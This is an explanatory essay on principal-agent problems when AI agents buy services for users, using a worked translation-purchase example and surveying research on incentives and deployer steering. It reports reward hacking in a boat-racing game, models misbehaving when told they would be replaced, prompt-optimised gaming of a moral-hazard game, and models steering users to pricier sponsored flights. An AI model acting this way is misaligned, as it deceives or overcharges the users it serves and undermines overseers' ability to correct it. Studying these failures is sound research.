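# Principal-agent problems when an AI agent buys services from a third party on a person's behalf

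## Who are the parties when an AI agent buys a service for someone?

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, leaves a decision to another, the agent, whose interests differ and whom the principal cannot fully observe. Economists have studied the problem formally since the early 1970s, mostly between shareholders and managers, employers and employees, or insurers and their customers. It now also arises when a person tells an AI agent (software, built on a learned model, that takes actions as well as writing text) to get something done, and the AI agent pays an outside provider to do it. The person cannot fully see how the AI agent chose the provider, and neither of them can fully see what the provider did.

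*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) defines an agency relationship as a contract under which one or more persons engage another person to perform a service for them that involves delegating some decision-making authority. Most later work uses this definition. The delegation of authority matters most here. A vending machine performs a service without deciding anything for the buyer, but an AI agent told to "get this manual translated" has to decide who does the work, at what price and to what standard.

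Take that instruction as a worked example. Mira wants a manual translated, and she leaves it to an AI agent to find a provider and pay. A sound translation is worth $1,000 to her and a flawed one is worth nothing. The provider has two ways of doing the job. An expert process costs it $250 and yields a sound translation 90% of the time. A cheap process, for instance a machine draft that nobody corrects, costs it $50 and yields a sound translation 40% of the time. The expected value that each creates, net of its cost, is:

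- expert process: 0.9 × $1,000 − $250 = $650
- cheap process: 0.4 × $1,000 − $50 = $350

The provider's choice of process therefore makes a $300 difference in value. The figures are fictional, and the one for the bad manual is generous, since a bad manual for a power tool could easily be worth less than no manual. They make it possible to say how much value is lost and at which point in the chain.

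### Why the deployer is a fourth party

The visible parties are Mira (the user), the AI agent and the provider. An AI agent cannot sign a contract, so Mira's contract is with the deployer, the company that runs the AI agent, sets its instructions and earns money from it. Jensen and Meckling define an agent as a "person" whom the principal engages. On a strict reading, Mira has therefore engaged the deployer, though the law may define "agent" differently.

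The deployer has interests of its own. It may collect a fee from sellers, as OpenAI did with Instant Checkout, a shopping feature it launched in 2025 and soon moved away from. It may also have a rival service to promote. According to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*, Amazon blocks other companies' shopping agents from its site while advertising its own. Even without money from sellers, a deployer that charges a flat monthly subscription gains if the search stops early, because it pays for the computation each time its AI agent compares another translator.

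For some purposes the AI agent can be treated as the deployer's tool, but we count it as one of four parties because it and the deployer can fail separately. The deployer may want Mira to get the best translator while the learned model misreads her request. Or the model may be able to find the best translator while the deployer's instructions favour someone else. Better training might fix the misreading, but it wouldn't change the deployer's instructions.

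A longer chain is also harder to analyse than a single link. Jensen and Meckling noticed that agency costs arise at every level of an organisation, because a manager depends on subordinates whom he cannot perfectly control. They analysed only the relationship between owners and top managers, because the rights and duties at other levels vary more and contracts spell them out less. Mira's purchase has at least two links, one from her to the AI agent and its deployer, and one from them to the provider. Other companies can be involved without being links in the chain. For example, Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) described a scheme in which Visa handles fraud detection, refunds and chargebacks (reversals of a card payment).

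### What AI agents buy, and what they can buy unasked

The best data on these purchases covers automated services that charge per call. One program pays another a few cents for a search result, some data or the output of a language model. Much of this runs on x402, a payment protocol that Coinbase launched in 2025. The seller's server answers a request with a price, the buyer's wallet signs a payment, and the server releases the result. The buyer doesn't need an account, and no person has to approve the sale. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) relayed figures from the blockchain-analysis company Chainalysis showing more than 138 million such payments on one network, Base, by September 2026. Across all networks, there were over 165 million payments, worth more than $50 million in total. AI model use was the largest category, followed by data and search.

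These purchases are tiny, and over 87% of those on Base are for ten cents or less. The count is of payments, not users, as a Turkish report on the same data, *Yapay zekanın kripto ödemeleri 138 milyonu aştı*, points out. A few busy programs could therefore account for a good part of it. Chainalysis sees a sign of lasting use in the share of wallets that received more money within 30 days of their first funding. That share rose from 70.6% for wallets first funded in the third quarter of 2025 to 89.3% for those first funded in the second quarter of 2026. But this comparison covers only wallets that made payments on at least two separate days, so it leaves out anyone who tried the system once and gave up.

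The Block's *Mastercard opens early access to AI agent payments* (2026) describes a Mastercard pilot in which Hype, a marketing agency, tried out an AI agent by having it put together a mock campaign for a protein bar. The agent bought social-media research from one provider and eight images from another, making nine payments within a budget Hype had approved. Each seller verified a signed payment voucher before delivering, which protects the seller against a buyer who cannot pay. The Block describes no similar step to protect the buyer against poor research.

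The second kind of purchase is human work, which includes Mira's translation if she gets the expert process. There is much less evidence of purchases of this kind. In Mastercard's own illustration, in Fortune (2026), a coffee shop authorises an AI agent to buy services from web and advertising providers. People would presumably supply some of those services, but the illustration describes what the product is for, not an actual sale. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) still lists as an open question whether an AI agent may pass parts of its task to other agents, human or artificial. Human work takes longer and costs far more than an automated call, and it gives the provider more room to skimp on care.

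AI agents can also buy consumer services such as travel and restaurant bookings. In July 2026 MoonPay, a payments company, launched a wallet that lets a Claude or ChatGPT agent pay to hold a restaurant table or buy a flight, Fortune (2026) reported. The buyer of a flight soon finds out whether the seat exists, so hidden shirking by the provider is less of a worry than the agent choosing a poor flight. Uptake looks modest. DoorDash and Uber have seen relatively few orders from AI agents, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you*, and United and Delta refuse to sell them tickets, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users*.

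*When AI Clicks "Pay"* (Earp-Thomas, 2026) distinguishes systems in which the user approves each payment from systems that pay automatically once preset conditions are met. As of late 2026, AI agents can generally pay automatically for software services but need approval for other purchases. Per-call services need no approval beyond the budget, although Mastercard's version is still a pilot. Among consumer services, ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI introduced on 13 November 2026, requires the user to authorise each purchase, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Lets AI Agents Make Purchases* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Duet also buys only with approval. In October, Walmart announced a looser scheme that lets customers allow an AI agent to spend up to a limit such as $50, $100 or $200. Approval of every purchase is still the default, and Walmart may ask for it even below the limit,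 according to a Polish overview, *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy*. The same overview cites a survey by Okta, an identity-software company, in which only 31% of respondents would let an AI agent complete a purchase unchecked.

Approving a purchase gives a person less control than it seems to. The ChatGPT Wallet screen shows the merchant, the items, the total and the card. Mira would see a translation company's name and a price, but not which other companies the AI agent had passed over or what the chosen one would do with the manual. She could stop a purchase that looked wrong, but the screen would not help her spot a bad translator charging a normal price.

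### What each party cannot see

*Agency Theory* (Zhang and Papagiannidis, 2025) describes the two standard cases in which a principal lacks information: hidden information before the contract and hidden action after it.

Hidden information is what one party knows about itself before the deal that the other party does not. The provider knows whether it has anyone capable of running the expert process, while the AI agent may have only the provider's claim to go on. This can lead to adverse selection, in which poor providers drive out good ones. A provider that always uses the cheap process can quote $200 and make a $150 profit, while an honest expert loses money on any price below $250. If the AI agent cannot tell the two apart and takes the lower quote, the expert gets no orders, and experts may eventually leave the market.

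Hidden action can occur after the order is placed. Even if the provider can do expert work and has agreed to, at a fixed price it keeps an extra $200 by running the cheap process instead. Economists call this temptation moral hazard. Zhang and Papagiannidis trace moral hazard to three conditions, and Mira's case meets them all: the provider knows what it did and she does not, it gains from a choice that hurts her, and no contract could list everything that goes into a careful translation. The quality of the translation does not prove which process the provider used, because the expert process fails one time in ten and the cheap one succeeds four times in ten. If Mira does not read the language, she may not even learn that the translation is flawed.

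The same two problems exist between Mira and her AI agent. Kolt observes that it may be hard to tell before use whether a general-purpose assistant can handle a specialised task, and afterwards whether it handled the task well. He adds that goals that are hard to turn into a measure beforehand are likely to be hard to measure afterwards. This seems right for translation. If Mira could define a sound translation precisely enough for software to select providers by that definition, she could also use it to check the result.

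| Who is in the dark | Before the order | After the order |
|---|---|---|
| Mira, about the AI agent and deployer | How well the AI agent judges translators; what the deployer's instructions favour | How widely the AI agent searched; why it chose this provider |
| Mira and the AI agent, about the provider | Whether the provider can run the expert process | Which process the provider ran |
| The deployer, about the purchase | What a sound translation is worth to Mira; how good the provider is | Which process the provider ran; whether the result served Mira |
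| The provider, about its customer | What the work is worth to Mira; how the AI agent ranks it against rivals | Whether anyone will check the translation |

The last cell lists the only gap in knowledge that can help Mira, because a provider that does not know whether it will be checked has some reason to act as if it will be.

### Agency costs and rent

Jensen and Meckling define agency costs as the sum of monitoring costs, bonding costs and residual loss. Monitoring cost is what the principal spends to watch or restrain the agent. They count budget limits and operating rules as monitoring, as well as observation, so the term covers a spending cap on an AI agent and the time Mira spends on an approval screen. Bonding cost is what the agent spends to guarantee its conduct, for example by putting down a deposit that it forfeits if the work is bad. Residual loss is the value the principal still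 loses, after sensible monitoring and bonding, because the agent's decisions differ from those that would have served the principal best.

The goal is to keep the total cost low. If a $100 inspection would reliably make the provider run the expert process, Mira should pay for it, because it would prevent a $300 loss. If the inspection cost $350, she should skip it and accept the $300 loss.

If Mira has agreed to a fixed price and the provider secretly runs the cheap process, her expected benefit falls from $900 to $400. Jensen and Meckling define residual loss by the principal's welfare, so at that price they would count the whole $500. But the provider saves $200 by running the cheap process, so that part of Mira's loss is the provider's gain. Nobody gets the remaining $300, and it is clearer to use the term residual loss only for that part.

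Rent here is the payment above cost that a provider needs in order to behave well. Suppose the provider will run the expert process only if it is paid $360 on average. The process costs $250, so the provider keeps $110. This rent is a transfer from Mira, so the full $650 of expected value remains, with $540 going to her and $110 to the provider. A large enough rent can still cause a residual loss. If good behaviour required a rent above $300, Mira would do better to buy the cheap process openly at its cost of $50, and the extra $300 of value from the expert process would be lost.

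## Does a theory made for self-interested people fit a learned system?

The standard agency model describes someone who wants money, dislikes effort, knows things the principal doesn't, and can lose something if the work goes badly. Mira's purchase passes through an AI agent, which fits little of this description, and the company that deploys the agent, which fits most of it.

| Assumption | Does it hold for the AI agent? | Does it hold for the deployer? |
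|---|---|---|
| It has goals of its own | Partly: training and instructions give it aims that can differ from the user's | Yes |
| It responds to pay | Not to a promised bonus, though some models follow payoffs that define the task | Yes |
| Effort costs it something | No: the deployer pays for the computation | Yes |
| It knows more than the user | Yes about the search, no about what the user needs | Yes about its instructions, often no about a particular purchase |
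| It has wealth to lose | No | Yes |
| Its type (its ability and habits) is stable | Only for one version of the model with one set of instructions | Roughly, as for other firms |
| Its errors are independent of other agents' errors | No: copies of a model share its faults | No: one bad instruction can affect all its users |

Because a deployer is a firm, economists can apply the theory to it with little change, but applying it to the AI agent is harder.

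### Goals, motives and competence

Kolt thinks that incentive pay, the usual remedy for divided loyalty, fits AI agents badly. Such pay relies on self-interest, which an AI agent arguably lacks. He quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who write that "robots don't necessarily care about money". Robots maximise whatever their designers program them to maximise. A designer could try to build in a concern for money, but Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver on why this might backfire. If an AI program cared about its own resources, then whenever it worked for someone else it would have the conflict of interest that agency law exists to address.

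An agent without self-interest can still pursue the wrong thing. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) points out that an AI system acts on the reward its designers wrote down, which may differ from what they wanted. OpenAI once rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to circle the targets without finishing the race. An agency problem can arise even with what the paper calls a "weakly strategic" system, which does well by its stated reward at people's expense. A "strongly strategic" system would go as far as rewriting its reward or manipulating people.

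*Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) describes a version closer to shopping. Companies typically judge a chat assistant by whether its answers seem helpful at the time, because the assistant can't observe what happens after the conversation. The assistant then behaves as if it wanted to seem helpful, and it may overemphasise a product's surprising features. In the paper's numerical example, a rational user gets no benefit from the assistant even though everything it tells her is accurate.

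In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue that delegation to a language model is a true agency problem when the model has private information and its goals conflict with the principal's. As evidence of such a conflict, they cite simulations in which models from several developers misbehaved after learning that they were about to be replaced. Those simulations show that a conflict of goals can arise without anyone intending it. But they are weak evidence about routine purchases, because the experimenters built them around a threat to the model, and ordering a translation involves no such threat.

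Kolt also argues that incentives often address the wrong fault. A chief executive who enriches himself at the shareholders' expense has a bad motive, but a customer-service system that misstates company policy in an unfamiliar situation lacks competence, which a bonus can't provide. Suppose Mira's AI agent hires a translator who runs the cheap process. Mira can't test whether the model or the deployer's instructions were to blame, but an auditor could, by repeating the search without the instructions. If the AI agent still picks the bad translator, the fault is a lack of competence.

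Agency theory does partly cover incompetence. An agent's ability is hidden information before the principal hires it, which makes it a problem of adverse selection. Kolt notes that John Hendry made a similar point in 2002 about "honest incompetence" in human agents. So Kolt's objection applies much more to bonuses and penalties than to testing an AI agent before relying on it.

### Does a promise of money change what a model does?

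Rauba and colleagues illustrate the classical remedy with a gold mine whose owner cannot see whether the miner works hard. A miner on a fixed wage shirks, and the owner's expected profit is $1,000. A $100 bonus for a good find gives the miner enough reason to work hard, which raises the expected profit to about $1,433. The bonus works because the miner wants money and prefers to avoid effort.

In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) tested whether the promise of money changes how well language models perform. They gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers or counting the zeros in a table. Each model attempted each task 20 times under each version of the prompt. The models got 68.1% of the answers right when the prompt ruled out payment and 68.6% when it promised $0.50 per correct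 answer. The difference is well within what chance would produce, and telling the models that they were human participants didn't change the result.

Many current language models write a longer or shorter chain of reasoning before they answer, so the computation behind an answer can vary. Belotti and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that language models "have no effort margin to adjust" because a model's architecture fixes that computation. Their experiment set reasoning to "high" where the model allowed it and capped its length, so a bonus had little room to add anything. The money was also imaginary. Still, the experiment does suggest that a deployer won't get better shopping from its AI agent by promising it a tip in the prompt.

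Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, found much the same in 240 runs with two models and 60 personal-assistant tasks. Motivational wording had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 62% of the time). Allocating more computing resources, however, raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost.

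Su treats such resources as a kind of salary, which an AI agent could earn through verified good work. But the experiment's results can be explained without that reading, because extra computation improves the work directly, much as a better dictionary helps a translator whether or not she sees it as a reward. Su's evidence that earned resources improve conduct over time comes from a simulation with the response to incentives built in. The method also costs 4.8 times as much, so even if it always succeeded, it would produce no more successes per dollar than a 21% success rate at the original cost. That is hard to justify for a ten-cent data query, but reasonable for choosing Mira's translator, where a mistake can cost $300.

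### The Dialogue Moral Hazard Game

Some models respond to payoffs when the payoffs define the choice they face. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) built a text game on economist Bengt Holmström's theory of moral hazard in teams. In that theory, each member bears the full cost of their own effort but receives only a share of what it produces, so members may skip work that would benefit the team.

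In the basic game, two AI agents each have a case with several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one, and to do so it must pay a query cost and give up the chance to answer a question for its own reward. It can then post a warning on a shared board. Each agent then chooses an option for its own case, and the team succeeds only if both choose the best safe option.

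Malenfant's most controlled version replaces the partner with a script. If the model queries, the team succeeds, and if it doesn't, the team fails. Answering its own question earns the model 0.35 points. Team success is worth one point in total, of which the model receives a share *α*, and a query costs *k*. A model that maximises its own score should therefore query only if:

*α* − *k* > 0.35, or *α* > 0.35 + *k*

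At a query cost of 0.10, helping benefits the model only if it receives more than 45% of the credit. Helping benefits the team whatever the model's share, because it produces one point and costs 0.45. A model with a 30% share therefore does better by refusing even though helping would benefit the team, which is Holmström's problem.

The whole study covers fourteen open-weight models, which anyone can download, and four frontier models. Five models played the controlled version, and each made 3,015 decisions across nine query costs.

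| Model | Average error in the predicted switching point | Queries just below that point | Queries just above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.013 | 0% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.024 | 0% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.030 | 14.8% | 100% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | No switching point | Over 50% | Over 50% |
| Fable 5 | No switching point | Over 50% | Over 50% |

Sol behaved almost exactly like the self-interested agent in a textbook, but Fable queried in 97.9% of the decisions in which querying lowered its own score. Opus did so in 46.3%, which is hard to see from its small average error. Both understood the payoffs, since they identified the higher-scoring action every time Malenfant asked. In some of their written explanations, they acknowledged the loss and gave priority to keeping the partner away from the unsafe option.

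Fable behaved quite differently in the full game, which had no script. Its query rate fell from 55.6% when queries were free to zero when each cost 0.40, and its team never succeeded at any query cost. Each rate comes from only 45 episodes, but the contrast is large. The controlled version alone is not enough evidence to call Fable a cooperative model.

Malenfant's payoffs mattered, while Belotti and colleagues' bonus did not. A likely reason is that the bonus rewarded accurate answers, which the prompt already required, whereas the payoffs defined what counted as doing well. On this reading, the payoffs worked as instructions, even though they looked like pay. This may not help Mira, because a model that tracks stated payoffs closely would presumably follow a deployer's instruction to favour high commissions as faithfully as an instruction to favour good translations.

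### What only the user knows

In most agency models, the agent has information that the principal lacks. Rauba and colleagues give three reasons why this is also true of language models. A language model works from a limited window of text that its supervisor may not have seen. Its decision procedure is hard to read from its internal parameters. And its explanation of a choice may be a reconstruction that leaves out the actual reasoning.

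*Getting in Contract with Large Language Models* (Kaltenpoth and Müller, 2025) applies the same idea to a company adopting a model, and matches hidden information and hidden actions to standard remedies. Before adoption, the company can test the model (screening) and read the developer's documentation (a signal). Afterwards, it can monitor the output.

The comparison with a used-car seller, which both papers use, is imperfect because the seller knows that the gearbox is failing, while a developer may not know that its model misjudges translators' portfolios. The model may also be unable to report the fault. Documentation can convey only what the developer knows, so it helps less here than a warranty does with a car. Testing still works because it doesn't require anyone to know about the fault beforehand.

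Mira, the principal, also has information that the AI agent needs but lacks. She knows that the manual is for professional electricians in Quebec, that its terms must match those of the previous edition, and that she could wait another week. Immorlica and colleagues model this reversed information gap as a delegated search. The user doesn't know which options exist, so she describes her preferences to an AI that knows the options but not what she values. The AI returns the option that scores best on that description, after subtracting any penalties its designer has attached to particular options.

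Penalties give the user a reason to misdescribe what she wants, which is risky when she cannot see the options. Suppose an expert freelancer charges $300 and an agency using the same process charges $400. Either gives Mira an expected benefit of $900, so after the price, the freelancer is worth $600 to her and the agency $500. The deployer penalizes freelancers by $150 because some of them are hard to pay. This lowers the freelancer's score to $450, so the AI agent picks the agency.

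Mira could avoid the penalty by insisting on a freelancer. If an expert freelancer is available, she gains $100. But if the only freelancer available runs the cheap process for $200, she gets $400 − $200 = $200, which is $300 less than the $500 she would get from the agency. She comes out ahead on average only if the chance of finding an expert freelancer is above 75%, and only the AI agent has the information about whether one is available.

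Bonuses and monitoring don't close this gap, because they serve to get effort or information out of an agent. A perfectly loyal AI agent would still order the wrong translation if it thought the readers were hobbyists in Paris. Mira has to supply the facts, and the AI agent has to recognise when to ask for them. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, sees the same difficulty in assistants that accompany a person all day, which have to estimate the person's condition because they never observe it directly. The paper is purely theoretical, but it usefully separates the principal, for whom the work is done, from the delegator, who assigns it. When the AI agent places the order, it becomes the delegator and Mira remains the principal. The translator will hear about the electricians only if the AI agent passes this on.

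### The instruction as an incomplete contract

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield relate this kind of missing information to the economics of incomplete contracts. A complete contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts are incomplete because people cannot foresee everything, extra clauses take time to write and money to enforce, and courts cannot verify some relevant facts. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose and plan to renegotiate once they know more.

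Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find close parallels in the design of rewards for AI systems. They conclude that misspecified rewards are routine, predictable and largely unavoidable. Their argument is about the rewards designers give a system, but it also applies to a user's request.

The instruction "Get this manual translated" leaves out most of what the AI agent needs to know, such as that the safety warnings matter more than the marketing text on the back cover, or that it shouldn't paste the unpublished manual into a free public translation site to compare samples. Mira could write all this down, but eventually the time it took to add another sentence would be worth more to her than the losses she could expect it to prevent. If a proper brief took two hours, she might do better to choose the translator herself.

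Contracts between people work despite their gaps because custom and law supply many of the missing terms. In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's example, a contract to buy 100 pounds of peas for $200 doesn't mention rotten peas, but the parties don't intend the buyer to pay for them. Kolt explains that agency law's default rule typically lets a human agent appoint a subagent only if the agent reasonably believes that the principal consents, or in an emergency when the agent can't reach the principal. A request to have a manual translated plausibly implies consent to hire a translator, but less clearly implies consent for the translator to pass the manual on to somebody else.

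In 2018 Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed research into AI systems that could fill gaps in their instructions the way people do. Language models have since learned many customs from their training text. A current model may well infer from them that safety warnings deserve the most care, but it can't infer that Mira can wait a week.

### Changing models and shared mistakes

Models of adverse selection usually treat an agent's ability as a fixed type, so what the principal learns about the agent remains useful later. An AI agent is steadier than a person in one respect. Belotti and colleagues note that its accuracy over repeated calls shows neither the learning nor the fatigue typical of human participants.

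But the deployer can replace the model overnight. On Belotti and colleagues' tasks, Google's Gemini Pro gained 22 percentage points between versions 2.5 and 3.1. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet gained 11 points between versions 3.7 and 4.5, but version 4.6 scored slightly lower. So if Mira's AI agent chose well in March, that is limited evidence that the one she uses in June will too.

New instructions can change an AI agent's behaviour even when the model stays the same. Malenfant used an optimisation method called GEPA to rewrite Muse's prompt to raise its score in the game. Team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the query rate fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The new prompt exploited the fact that the option with the highest visible value was the unsafe one, so Muse did not need to ask. When Malenfant removed this pattern, success fell to 12.5%, and when he reversed it, success fell to zero. A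 deployer that tunes its AI agent on past purchases could get a similar result. If expensive translators had usually been good ones, the AI agent might learn to choose by price instead of checking, which would no longer work if cheap translators raised their prices.

The assumption of independent errors matters because principals often learn by comparing agents. Suppose Mira asks a second AI agent to check the first one's choice, and each misjudges one translator in ten. Both will misjudge the same translator 1% of the time if their errors are independent, but 10% of the time if they run the same model and make the same mistakes. In the second case, the second agent catches none of the first one's errors.

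Using a different model should help, though less than it would if the models' errors were independent. Across the 23 models that Belotti and colleagues tested, average accuracy was only 25.0% on Sudoku and 27.2% on counting zeros, which means many of the models had the same weaknesses. But some mistakes were evidently not shared, since picking the best model for each task gave 93.1% accuracy, compared with 82.5% for the best single model.

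### Treating the deployer as the economic agent

One option is to model the deployer as the economic agent and the AI as its technology, because money and effort matter to the deployer. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) does this for a generic business that uses language models to do work for a client. The business chooses which model to run and how much computation to use, and the client sees neither choice. Quality rises with computation but eventually levels off. Sreenivas and Larson derive the best linear contract, which pays the business a fixed share of the value of its output, and find that the business switches to another model once its share passes a threshold.

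Suppose Mira's deployer can search for a translator with a small model, which costs it $1 and finds an expert 60% of the time, or a large model, which costs it $5 and finds one 80% of the time. An expert adds $300 of value, so the large model adds 0.2 × $300 = $60 on average for an extra $4. On a flat subscription, the deployer bears the $4 and receives none of the $60, so it runs the small model. If it received a share of the value, it would switch to the large model once that share exceeded $4 ÷ $60, or about 7%.

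Sreenivas and Larson calibrated their model with pairs of open-weight language models on two standard tests, MATH and MMLU-Pro. They then let simple trial-and-error algorithms play both the client and the business, and the algorithms settled close to the strategies the theory predicts. This supports the theory for parties that pursue their payoffs and can learn from repeated attempts, but a user who buys one translation a year won't have that opportunity.

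Immorlica and colleagues take the opposite view and argue that it is increasingly useful to model the AI itself as an economic agent, because training gives it implicit preferences that neither the user nor a simple cost figure captures. They treat the technology model as a special case in which those preferences are trivial. The disagreement arises partly because the models serve different purposes. The deployer is the right party to model when deciding whom to pay, penalise or sue, partly because the AI agent has no wealth from which to pay damages. But the AI agent's learned tendencies matter when predicting which translator it will choose, and the deployer's profit motive may explain little of that choice.

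The technology model also assumes that the deployer controls its technology, but OpenAI's boat-racing system did something its designers hadn't anticipated. A deployer might likewise have every incentive to serve Mira well and still run an AI agent that does things neither of them authorised.

### What agency theory can and cannot predict

Agency theory offers limited help with unauthorised actions. In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) examined the economist Robin Hanson's claim that this literature is strong evidence against some catastrophic AI scenarios because the agency losses it describes are usually modest. They found that the literature provides little evidence either way.

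The theory does support some general predictions. If an agent's interests diverge from the principal's and monitoring is imperfect, the agent can expect to earn some rent. This rent tends to grow as the task becomes more complex and opaque, and to shrink when similar agents compete. Carlier and Davidson add that competition among AI agents could be unusually strong because an AI is easy to copy. In Mira's case, the rent would go to the deployer, so the number of competing deployers would matter more than the number of copies.

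Predictions about the size of the rent are much less reliable. Carlier and Davidson warn that small changes in an agency model's assumptions can completely change the best contract. The models also rarely feature a principal who is less capable than the agent. After an extensive search that included asking several contract theorists, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal was the less rational party. Users of AI agents may often be less capable than their agents, at least at comparing hundreds of translators.

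The most serious limitation is that nearly all the models assume the principal knows every action open to the agent. Carlier and Davidson discussed an extreme example with the economist Daniel Garrett. In the example, loosely based on one in a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a principal rewards an AI for reducing carbon dioxide and expects it to capture the gas. She doesn't know that a certain chemical reaction would also reduce carbon dioxide but would kill everyone, so she has unknowingly given the AI an incentive to cause that reaction. Garrett suggested that economists pay little attention to such cases because the conclusion follows so immediately from the assumptions. Their scarcity in the literature therefore doesn't show that they are rare in practice.

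In Mira's case, the equivalent risk is that the unpublished manual ends up on a public translation site. An economist who models her AI agent as choosing between a wide search and a narrow one would miss that risk, however carefully they worked out the incentives.

One branch of agency theory, optimal delegation, leaves out wages and studies how a principal should restrict what the agent can do. Carlier and Davidson doubted that it would help with very advanced AI, because it assumes that the restrictions will hold. Some restrictions can hold for an ordinary purchase. For example, a payment network can refuse any charge above $400, whatever the AI agent attempts, but it cannot stop the agent from uploading the manual, because the upload involves no charge.

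## Does the AI agent choose for the user or for the company that runs it?

A spending cap limits how much an AI agent can pay, but not which translator it chooses within the cap, and the deployer may prefer a particular one. Steering means choosing or recommending a provider because the choice benefits the deployer, not the user. Travel agents and financial advisers who earn commissions face the same temptation, but their customers can look at the alternatives, while a user who delegates the whole purchase may never see them.

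### How the deployer's interest gets in

The simplest way for a deployer to steer an agent's choices is through the system prompt, the standing instructions it gives the model before any user's request. One sentence there, such as "favour our partner agencies", can affect every user's purchases. If the deployer instead rewards the model during training for sales that earned a commission, the model may come to favour the providers that pay commission, and there will be no instruction for anyone to find. Models may also pick up preferences that nobody intended. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* starts from the hypothesis that models favour some information sources over others.

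A deployer can also influence an AI agent's choice by controlling what the model sees, without changing the model itself. If the search tool lists partner translation agencies first or leaves others out, an agent that faithfully picks the best translator on the list still serves the deployer. Making a partner the default has a similar effect whenever the user doesn't name a provider. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) models a platform that earns commissions on the two products it hosts but not on a third product sold elsewhere. The platform's AI can find all three, which exposes the hosted products to outside competition. A real platform could avoid that competition by excluding outside products from the search.

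A company that runs an AI agent has a motive to steer users toward sellers that pay it commissions. If the company has its own translation service, it has an even stronger motive to steer them there, because it keeps the whole profit on each order.

In *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, Stocker and Lehr (2025) call developers, platforms and advertisers "shadow principals" when an AI agent serves their aims without the user's knowledge. Stocker and Lehr expect some advertising money to move from websites to AI development as agents do more of the browsing. Sellers and marketplaces can also influence an agent without the deployer's help through ranking, pricing and page design, which *CAVEAT* (2026) calls commercial steering.

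Some of these routes are much easier to audit than others. An auditor could expose a biased prompt by repeating the search without the deployer's instructions, but this would not expose a preference that came from training. To catch a narrowed search, the auditor could compare the services the tool lists with those available on the open market.

### When both sides pay the intermediary

Economists call it common agency when several principals try to influence one agent. Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston published the standard analysis in 1986. In their model, each principal separately offers the agent payments that depend on what the agent does. Under certain conditions, these competing offers lead the agent to the choice with the highest total value for everyone involved. But that only happens if every principal with a stake in the choice can tie a payment to it.

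Suppose an expert translator and one that uses the cheap process both quote Mira $400. The expert would make a profit of $150 and the other translator $350, and each can offer the deployer up to its full profit for the order. If only the translators pay the deployer, the one using the cheap process wins with any commission above $150.

The expert's work is worth $900 to Mira on average, so she gains $500 after paying the $400 price. The cheap translator's work is worth $400 to her, so she gains nothing. She would therefore pay the deployer up to $500 to choose the expert. Together, she and the expert could offer $650, more than the cheap translator's $350, and the deployer would choose the expert.

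Mira doesn't make that offer because she can't tell which translator is the expert, and her flat subscription costs the same either way. So only the sellers bid, and the one that skimps on the work can bid the most. Commissions can therefore make adverse selection worse, at least when prices are similar and bad work doesn't hurt the provider later.

*How (Not) to Pay for Advice* (2012), by Roman Inderst and Marco Ottaviani, models commissions in markets such as financial advice. In the model, an adviser has to make an effort to learn which product suits a customer, and product providers pay the adviser only for sales. If customers are wary of the adviser's motives, commissions can be a good way to get the adviser to do the research. If customers naively believe the advice is neutral, providers charge high prices and use high commissions to exploit them. Mandatory disclosure can protect naive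 customers, and stronger competition also helps. Banning or capping commissions could leave the adviser with too little reason to find out what the customer needs.

Disclosing commissions can also reduce efficiency. In another 2012 paper, *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, Inderst and Ottaviani model two sellers competing for an adviser's recommendation. The seller with lower costs can afford a higher commission, and sending it more customers can be efficient. Disclosure weakens the effect of the commission and may shift sales to the seller with higher costs. This argument for hidden commissions doesn't apply to Mira, whose cheap translator has low costs only because it does worse work.

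Competition among deployers restrains steering only if users can find out that they got a bad deal. A traveller can check a fare on another site in a minute and switch to a different assistant. But someone who buys a translation may never learn that it was flawed, so a deployer that steers them loses little business. Translators competing for the deployer's favour also push commissions up.

### The sponsored-flight experiments

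*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do when a deployer's interest conflicts with a user's. A system prompt told each model to act as a flight-booking assistant and encouraged but did not require it to favour certain sponsoring airlines. The model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one at roughly half the price. The study covered 23 models from seven families, with 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user.

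Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5.

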